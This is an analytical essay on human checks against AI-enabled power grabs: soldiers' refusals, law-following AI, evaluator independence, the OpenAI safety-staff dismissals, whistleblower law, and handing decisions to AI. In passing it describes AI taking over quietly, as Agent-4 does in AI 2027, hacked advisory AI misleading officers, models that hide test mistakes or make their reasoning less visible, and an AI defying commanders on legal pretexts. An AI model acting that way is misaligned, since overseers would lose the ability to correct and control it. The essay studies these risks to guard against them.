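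The plotters would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening. But they would need AI much more capable than anything available when the report appeared in April 2025, and the military routes also require machines that can fully replace soldiers. AI has advanced quickly since then, so those machines now seem likely to take longer to arrive than the AI.

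*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting. Officials and soldiers use discretion every day, as when a clerk interprets a rule generously or a police officer decides not to charge a crowd. A government that automates their jobs loses this discretion, even if it only wanted to save money or keep up with a rival state. The paper notes that AI systems, if a government can control them, do not take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. Most citizens would welcome an end to the bribes, but the same change would also remove the objections.

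The paper supports this with the example of states that depend on oil revenue. Governments that can fund themselves without taxing citizens tend to be less accountable to them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police, so the analogy suggests only what happens when a state needs its citizens' money less.

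Both arguments concern large numbers of ordinary people, which makes this safeguard unlike the others. A plotter needs thousands of people to go along and does not know which of them will refuse, so nobody has to identify a few exceptional soldiers in advance.

### What happens when plotters give the order

The history of coups is less reassuring than the theory. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The dataset behind that count, by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, contains 457 attempts, so about half failed, but even in those the plotters had found enough willing people to begin.

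Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in coups and attempted coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers and ending up on the losing side. They therefore try to guess what everyone else will do. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that they have already won can get the rest of the army to go along, including many who dislike the coup. If Singh is right, an officer's refusal depends less on his conscience than on whether he expects others to refuse too.

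This means AI could help a coup long before it can replace soldiers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for advice. The plotters hack the system so that it tells all the officers at the same time that the coup has broad support and has almost succeeded. Officers who could telephone one another, or who used different systems, would be harder to mislead.

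South Korean soldiers recently helped make an order fail. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had orders to drag lawmakers out. Some soldiers broke in through the windows, but many moved slowly and avoided force, and one colonel told reinforcements to wait rather than cross a bridge on the way. Crowds and parliamentary staff blocked the troops' path. Within about two and a half hours, 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

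Hardly anyone there had to mutiny, because going slowly gave the lawmakers the couple of hours they needed. Robots that followed orders could have reached the chamber much sooner. The soldiers don't deserve all the credit, since parliament was also ready to vote and the public turned out at midnight.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. But soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that is about to fall, so some defections resulted from a campaign's success rather than causing it. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns did not involve large defections, which suggests that soldiers are an important check but not always a necessary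 one.

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from coups by dividing armed force, for example by keeping a presidential guard outside the army's command. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that such divisions make coups more likely to fail, although creating a new force can provoke resentful officers into attempting one. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies the idea to governments that depend on AI, and cautions that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. An army with robots from three manufacturers would fail this test if all the robots ran on one company's model.

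### Arkhipov and Petrov

The most famous refusals come from the Cold War, when two Soviet officers are said to have saved the world. Their cases bear on whether one person at the right post can stop a catastrophe that a system is about to cause, rather than on coups, since neither officer faced one.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and small explosive charges were going off around the hull. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

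Arkhipov could see no more than Savitsky could, but he had the standing to object. He was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade and happened to be travelling on this boat, so the captain could not just tell him to be quiet. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov alone voted no. Historians dispute this. Arkhipov himself said in 1997 that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and Savitsky mistook this for an attack. In both accounts, a frightened captain nearly made a terrible mistake while a respected colleague was beside him.

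On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from a new satellite system. When the system reported one American missile launch and then four more, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system well enough to distrust it. Ground radar, which would have taken several more minutes to detect real missiles, later showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

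Petrov could only decide what to report, not whether to launch, and the officers above him might also have doubted an attack by five missiles. But a false report of an attack would have left Soviet leaders with minutes to decide how to respond, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that he went against procedure, and asks whether military AI systems could permit such disobedience.

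Keeping a person in Petrov's position would not be enough. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when AI agents gather and combine intelligence, the judgement of the people who receive it no longer meets the requirements of ethics and policy. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he understood them and could wait for data from a second kind of sensor. An officer who sees only an AI system's conclusion has neither that understanding nor a second source to check it against.

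These stories do not show that somebody will usually refuse. Arkhipov and Petrov are famous because they were right and disaster did not follow. Nobody celebrates an officer who objected and was ignored, or one whose objection turned out to be foolish. Some false alarms must also have passed because of luck or a technical check, while the person on duty did exactly what the manual said. Estimating how often human judgement helps would require a record of all these occasions, which nuclear forces do not publish. The estimate would also have to count Savitsky, who held a key position and nearly fired.

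### When soldiers obey, and when they lead

Many soldiers carry out appalling orders. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese, most of them old men, women and children. War on the Rocks describes how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged the officer in charge. His crew saved lives, but they were one crew facing an infantry company in which only a few men had refused to shoot.

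A government can also replace those who refuse. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and the unit went in under other officers. Xu had knowledge, high rank and time to act, and lacked only protection from removal. A single general's refusal does little to stop an operation unless his deputy also refuses.

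Ghiotto (2025) argues that the American military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival, because its members have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders. But that duty covers only unlawful orders. A careful plotter would declare an emergency first and have lawyers approve each step, and a lieutenant with ten minutes to decide could not work out whether the order was constitutional.

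She would probably ask a military lawyer, so the independence of those lawyers matters too. Moore, in *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, recounts that Pete Hegseth, then the US defense secretary, removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Critics replied that this was what a leader would do before breaking the law. Whatever the motive, the removals showed how quickly a government can replace the lawyers soldiers rely on.

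The most serious objection is that soldiers and officials are often the plotters. Nearly all the coups in Powell and Thyne's dataset were carried out by people in the armed forces or the governing elite. Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed far more often than those from the lower ranks, largely because generals can more easily convince everyone that they have won. Automating some military jobs could therefore make a conventional coup harder, because a disloyal colonel would have fewer troops to lead. But it would also move power to whoever controls the machines, which is an improvement only if none of those people want to seize power.

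There may also be no single order to refuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that elected leaders now erode democracy step by step more often than by a classic coup. Soldiers are best placed to stop an attempt that uses open military force. In a gradual attempt, a tax inspector who receives a slightly odd list of people to audit, or a programmer who removes one person's access to a database, may not realise that she is part of a larger plan.

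### Keeping refusal possible

If people's ability to refuse is worth keeping, a government can reserve some jobs for people, or require any AI that does such jobs to refuse what a decent official would refuse. Forethought proposes both kinds of measure for autonomous weapons, though it is quite uncertain about the details.

| Measure | What it makes harder | How a plotter might get round it |
|---|---|---|
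| Only human soldiers may use force against citizens at home | Sending robots against protesters or a parliament | Call the protesters foreign invaders |
| Each officer commands a small group of weapons | One person ordering the whole force | Replace the officers who object |
| Several people must approve a large operation, and a court can veto it | Acting before anyone else knows | Appoint friends to the posts |
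| The AI refuses unlawful orders | Using machines to do what soldiers would refuse | Make the order look lawful |
| Independent companies supply the weapons and the AI used to design them | A secret loyalty spreading through the whole force | Persuade every supplier to use one model |
| People hold an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement | Continuing a coup after others discover it | Take control of the switch |

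The ban on domestic use is probably the easiest to enforce, because a soldier or journalist can see whether an armed robot is standing outside parliament without having to work out what the law requires in a crisis. But Forethought calls the idea speculative, and a government facing an armed uprising would want exceptions. Splitting command among officers keeps the advantage that South Korea had, since each officer in the chain can delay an order, but its effectiveness depends on the officers.

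Teaching AI to refuse illegal orders is more ambitious. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever this helped the person they served. They point out that fear of prosecution restrains human subordinates, even when the president who gives the order has immunity. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if the government shows, before using them, that the agents obey the law.

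Anthropic already asks something similar of its own models. Its constitution for Claude says that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and tells Claude to think of itself as one of them and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic provides to the US military, where the comparison matters most.

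The same paper credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company has resisted any state. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Defense Department gave it a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Suppliers, like soldiers, can evidently refuse a government's demands, and the government can try to punish them for it.

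Allowing AI to refuse orders is also risky, because a misaligned system might disobey its commanders and cite a legal reason. Anthropic limits this risk by asking Claude to decline to take part in a coup, which is much narrower than permission to fight one. Refusing to work could disrupt a military operation, but it would not let an AI seize control of a government.

The harder problem is who interprets the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this as an open question because American presidents claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If an AI agent defers to the president's interpretation, it will not refuse anything the president wants. If it relies on its own, a clever argument or a hidden password might still get it to comply. Forethought considers giving the decision to a committee, but notes that AI systems that always obeyed the committee would let its members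 stage a coup.

No design guarantees that a military AI will refuse unlawful orders, so a legislature would be wise to test these systems before buying them. Testers could give the AI a long series of orders from a simulated president, starting with lawful ones and ending with the arrest of the opposition, and record which order it first refused. They could then run the same test on serving officers. If the officers refused earlier, the legislature would know that replacing them with the AI would weaken the check on unlawful orders.

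## Selecting the people and protecting them from removal

The term "trusted insider" doesn't specify who trusts the person. A chief executive, safety researchers, the White House and the public would each choose different people for key positions working on a frontier model, and someone one of them trusts completely may be unacceptable to the others. The people chosen also have to keep their positions after the first serious disagreement, because those who lose an argument about a launch will look for reasons to distrust whoever stopped it.

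### What to look for in a candidate

People with the expertise to oversee AI companies often lack independence from them. Someone who can tell whether a strange test result is a software bug or an attempt at deception has usually worked at a frontier AI company, or hopes to, and may have friends there and own its shares. A retired judge has none of these ties but would have to trust what the engineers said. Governments often make people wait a year or two between working for a company and overseeing it, but in AI much of what they know would be out of date by then. It may work better to bar people only from assessing their former employer, although they could then be too harsh on its rivals.

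Selecting people for a strong commitment to safety can narrow the range of political views among them. People who think AI could kill everyone have the strongest motive to act on a warning, but if they fill every seat on a panel, outsiders will see them as a faction. They may also share blind spots. For example, they might read every ambiguous result as a sign of misalignment but pay little attention to how a government might misuse the model. The panel could include a few people who are fairly relaxed about AI risk, provided they write down in advance which test results would change their minds. If one of them then supports a halt, critics will find it much harder to dismiss the halt as alarmism.

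Security vetting can also exclude people who are willing to dissent, or give someone a way to remove them later. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing in which this advice was one of the charges against him. The government annulled the decision only in 2022. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision. So whoever controls a clearance can end a career without having to defend a dismissal. If an AI company rejects or removes an evaluator on security grounds, an outsider with the right clearance should therefore be able to see the evidence.

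### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its followers concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best ways to do this. Its donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and many people who now work in the field entered it through the movement. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud.

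When AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, an argument broke out over who the evaluators should be. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another researcher had just left Anthropic for METR.

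METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies. Defenders of the evaluators added that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judging what those companies' models can do.

The critics complain that evaluators are too committed to the movement's fears, which would lead them to exaggerate the danger, and too friendly with the companies, which would lead them to play it down. In its November review of Anthropic, METR did not clearly do either. It accepted the company's view of the overall risk but questioned its view of the warning threshold. This one review is weak evidence against the stronger versions of both complaints.

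The complaint about personal ties is the more serious of the two. A belief about AI risk is not a conflict of interest, and an evaluator can defend it with evidence. Marriages, friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to defend that way, and they can make a sound report look suspect. METR's reply addresses whether Christiano was on the board during the investigation, but under a strict conflict-of-interest policy it would also matter when talks about the appointment began.

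Excluding everyone with such ties would leave too few people who know how to test for scheming. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates security flaws in software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. Evaluators who may be too friendly would then be replaced by ones with a commercial reason to find fault. It would be better for evaluators to publish their funding, shareholdings, past employers and close family ties, to stand aside from cases that involve them, and to work alongside people from outside the movement.

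### The missing public mandate

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest would still be a private person making decisions on behalf of the public. Voters did not elect Anthropic's trustees or METR's staff, and cannot replace them if they make a terrible mistake. Dave Karpf (2026), who teaches political communication at George Washington University, raised this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise them once they become inconvenient, and that an industry should not design its own regulation.

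Karpf shares Gyges's objection that bank supervisors, unlike METR, have government backing. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the likely result to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

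The argument about pay is convincing, although people also move the other way, as METR's recruit from Anthropic did. The disagreement about regulation is smaller than it looks, because Amodei also wants outside evaluation to be mandatory. Karpf worries that Anthropic would have too much influence over the rules.

A law setting out how evaluators are appointed and what they may do would give them a public mandate that a company could not cancel. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, though lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. But evaluators appointed by a government are a poor safeguard against that government. Such appointments can also be unstable, as the rapid turnover of directors at the US testing centre shows.

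If several parties shared the appointments, it would be harder for any one of them to fill the posts with friends. In commercial arbitration, for example, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to chair the panel. A frontier AI company and a legislative committee could each name one member of a safety panel, and those two members could choose a chair from a list drawn up by a scientific academy. But they may act as advocates for whoever chose them, and may agree only on a chair who has never said anything controversial.

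A limited power also needs less of a mandate. It is easier to justify letting an unelected panel delay a launch for 30 days, after which a court or regulator must confirm the decision, than letting it ban a model permanently.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

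OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after a news article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to see their Signal messages. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It reportedly found that their chats with him used disappearing messages.

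OpenAI first said that the three researchers it dismissed had handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken its trust, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports. The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It also denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence.

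The three responded on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied leaking to the press, doing anything improper in their dealings with METR, or giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. He said communicating with METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to act on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

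Outsiders cannot tell who is right from what the two sides have published, because OpenAI investigated the case, judged it and kept the evidence. OpenAI had reason to worry about security, since one of its engineers had been arrested weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging a meeting room. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI could have behaved in much the same way whether it had found a real leak or wanted to get rid of three persistent critics.

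In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Both had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two cases might show that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against safety staff. But safety researchers also have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, because much of their field works outside the company, so strict rules would catch more of them even if applied fairly.

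The letter raised concerns that current employees were now afraid to speak and that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting METR's access. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though its terms were narrower than Altman had promised.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter also claimed, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, well-placed employees correctly warned the company and their warning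 had no effect.

Two fairly easy changes would make a similar dispute less damaging. A company could give anyone who deals with outside evaluators a written list of what they may share, so that they don't break the rules by doing their job well. It could also have a board committee or an outside lawyer examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone from a named safety post.

### What the law protects

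California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American law to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies specifically. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The EU and a bill in Congress take broader approaches.

| | SB 53, as enacted | EU rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
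|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders, managers, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
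| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The company or the authorities; the public only in limited circumstances | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Remedy | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

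SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who sees a model hide a mistake in a handful of tests might struggle to show that she had reasonable grounds to fear anything on that scale. But if she shows in court that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and pass those reports to directors every quarter.

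The cases of the three former OpenAI researchers show gaps in the law. SB 53 would not protect a conversation with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is among the recipients it lists. The researchers might have a stronger claim if they had given their managers a warning that met the act's standard and could show that it contributed to their dismissal. Even then, Wang might have to argue that a programme manager was responsible for addressing the risk. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, but much of what worries safety staff breaks no law. Embedded evaluators are not the company's employees, so SB 53 does not cover them.

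From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act within the deadline, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. Because these protections work through each member state's own law, a researcher in a company's Dublin office can rely on them much more easily than a colleague in San Francisco, where most of the important decisions are made.

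Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would also stop companies from making staff waive these rights or take disputes to private arbitration. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025. Casar and his colleagues were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise in October 2026, and a federal law of this kind would have made much of that promise unnecessary.

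### What happens to people who speak up

The best-known evidence on whistleblowers comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases detected by someone other than the company's management, employees accounted for 17%, the news media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, for 7%.

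Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. The figure comes from their own accounts and covers a few dozen people at most. It also leaves out anyone whose warning led the company to fix the problem quietly, which might be the most common good outcome. Even so, a potential whistleblower who saw the figure would be reasonable to stay quiet.

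Financial rewards appeared to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets someone who reveals fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, which makes whistleblowing especially rewarding in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

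Rewards would be harder to arrange for warnings about AI than for reports of fraud. A fraud reward can come from the money a court recovers, but a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before any harm has happened, when there is nothing to recover. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for reports that lead a regulator to act, or cover several years of salary for people who lose their jobs for reporting.

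An embedded evaluator may also need protection from her own employer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from the inside, and fired her after seven months. She sued, saying her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge threw out the case in 2014, partly because the law she relied on covered breaches of a law or regulation, and the standard she thought Goldman had failed to meet was official guidance. Many AI safety commitments are voluntary, so an evaluator who reported a breach of one would face the same problem.

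### Making removal harder, and what it costs

Legal protection mostly helps after someone has lost her job, and a lawsuit can take years. A safeguard against a dangerous launch has to keep her in the post when she objects. The people who set up a key position can build in some protection from the start, but every form of protection involves a tradeoff.

**Fixed terms.** A three-year term stops a company from quietly declining to renew someone's contract after a difficult month. The term should not be renewable, or the holder will want to please whoever decides on renewal. The company may then be stuck with someone mediocre, or with an expert whose knowledge is out of date. A fixed term gives little protection if the holder can be dismissed before it ends. FBI directors serve for up to ten years, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four.

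The contract can allow **removal only for cause** and list the permitted reasons, such as serious misconduct or a proven leak. OpenAI would say it had cause to dismiss its three researchers, so who judges the reasons matters as much as the list. The remedy for an improper dismissal also matters. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again. A frontier company could instead suspend someone's access on full pay while an outside panel decides the case within ten days. Any objection they have made to a launch would remain in force until then. The drawback is that a real spy, or someone who is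 plainly wrong, could hold up a launch for up to ten days.

Paying evaluators from a fund that no single company controls would deal with part of Karpf's objection, but the salaries would have to be high. One hundred evaluators on $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, four times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The companies could easily afford this, since it is less than 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

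**Limits on equity.** A safety lead who holds $10 million of her company's shares loses $2 million if her objection lowers the share price by 20%. Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff were threatened with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. People with halt authority could sell their shares when they take the post and receive cash instead, but shares are a large part of pay in this industry, and some of the best candidates would refuse. The US government reduces a similar problem by letting officials defer the tax when they must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest. Congress would have to extend this to private evaluators.

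Someone other than the chief executive should choose the safety lead's successor in advance. Otherwise, the chief executive could remove her and have a friendlier deputy sign off the next day. The successor should also be unable to lift an existing hold for, say, 14 days without new test results. But naming a successor makes a dismissal less disruptive, and so a little more tempting, and gives a plotter a second person to win over or threaten ahead of time. Keeping the name secret from the chief executive would make that person harder to target, though the successor would then find it difficult to follow the work closely enough to take over at short notice.

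## Keeping the positions in human hands as AI takes over the work

A safety lead who has a fixed term and a good salary, and who must approve every launch, can still lose her influence over those decisions without being dismissed. If AI agents run the tests, write the summaries and recommend what to do, she may end up signing whatever they send her.

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained why this could happen even if developers mostly succeed in making AI do what they intend. He expected AI to become better than people at basically all jobs. AI-run companies could then operate much faster than human-run ones, and would be easier to manage because AI doesn't need the same motivation or pay. He thought AI might come to run armies and governments too.

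### Schulman's leash

He proposed building AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. He called this a "leash", although the AI would enforce it on itself. The person approving would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "OK", so the AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her.

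Schulman thought developers could start on this immediately, since having an AI ask before it spends a user's money also protects against phishing. But he called the idea deeply flawed, partly because companies would be under pressure to drop anything that slowed them down. He worried most that regulators would stop AI from doing work it ought to do. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because their union lobbied for them, and every other occupation could ask for the same protection.

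In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Schulman that companies and countries that keep people in the loop would lose to those that don't. Schulman replied that governments would then need a rule against running a company with no humans in the loop, and that either every country or every provider of AI models would have to agree to it. Patel pointed out that somebody would also have to define which processes were important and monitor every firm. Schulman accepted that this would be difficult, but thought that AI-run firms, though better most of the time, might occasionally fail very badly. Making people liable for such failures might give firms a reason to keep humans involved.

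A rule for model providers looks more practical than one for every business, because there are far fewer providers. But anyone who can download a model and retrain it could remove the restriction. Checking that a person approved something is also much easier than checking that she understood it. Quizzing her is a good idea, but the AI requesting approval shouldn't write both the lesson and the questions.

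Some executives already say they cannot keep people in every loop. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings: "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero said that an agent can go quite far alone when a task has a clear right answer, but that removing the human is really hard when the task takes judgement. Deciding whether to release a frontier model takes a lot of judgement, so by her reasoning it should be one of the last decisions handed over entirely to AI.

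### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand over trust when an AI could do them serious harm if it chose to, and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the AI makes them in practice, even if a human still formally approves them.

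*AI 2027* gives an example of trusted people holding key positions without controlling the decisions. By September 2027 in the story, thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 help secure the network they run on and are designing their own successor. If Agent-4 is misaligned, the company has probably already lost control. Yet for months afterwards, chief executives and politicians still argue about what to do and give orders that the AI obeys. A board that checked only who was giving the orders would see nothing wrong.

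A company could let an AI make decisions without trusting it. For example, the AI might choose which experiments to run each night, and researchers might approve its list without reading it, but the experiments would run on computers isolated from anything important. A bad list would waste money but do little other harm. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine this on a large scale, because the controls would have to restrain AIs that were making all of society's important decisions.

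He compares the handover of decisions to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour. Similarly, a safety lead has handed over a decision if her colleagues can predict it from the AI's recommendation alone and her own views make no difference.

One commenter found the idea of handing over trust too vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, the commenter argued, but nobody would say that the shareholders had handed over trust to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how far power is concentrated in one AI. Those questions are easier to answer, but Kokotajlo's distinction guards against a misleading claim. A company that has let an AI run its security can still truthfully say that humans make all its important decisions, even though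 their authority to order a halt may be worthless because the AI could ignore the order.

### The case for deferring to AI

Some people who worry about misalignment think the plan should include deliberately handing decisions to AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive as AI improves, and that controlling a sufficiently capable AI will become infeasible. It recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Such AIs would be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee than more capable ones, but might still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

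Humans could start by deferring to AIs on some tasks while keeping others. For example, if the AIs were good at safety research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices. The AIs would also have to remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from a chosen group of people. Redwood Research hopes that reasonably trustworthy AIs would make their successors even more trustworthy. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rivals, it tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that the AIs would manage the risks.

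That estimate depends on the good start. The essay mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming, which is a large part of the difficulty. It also says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

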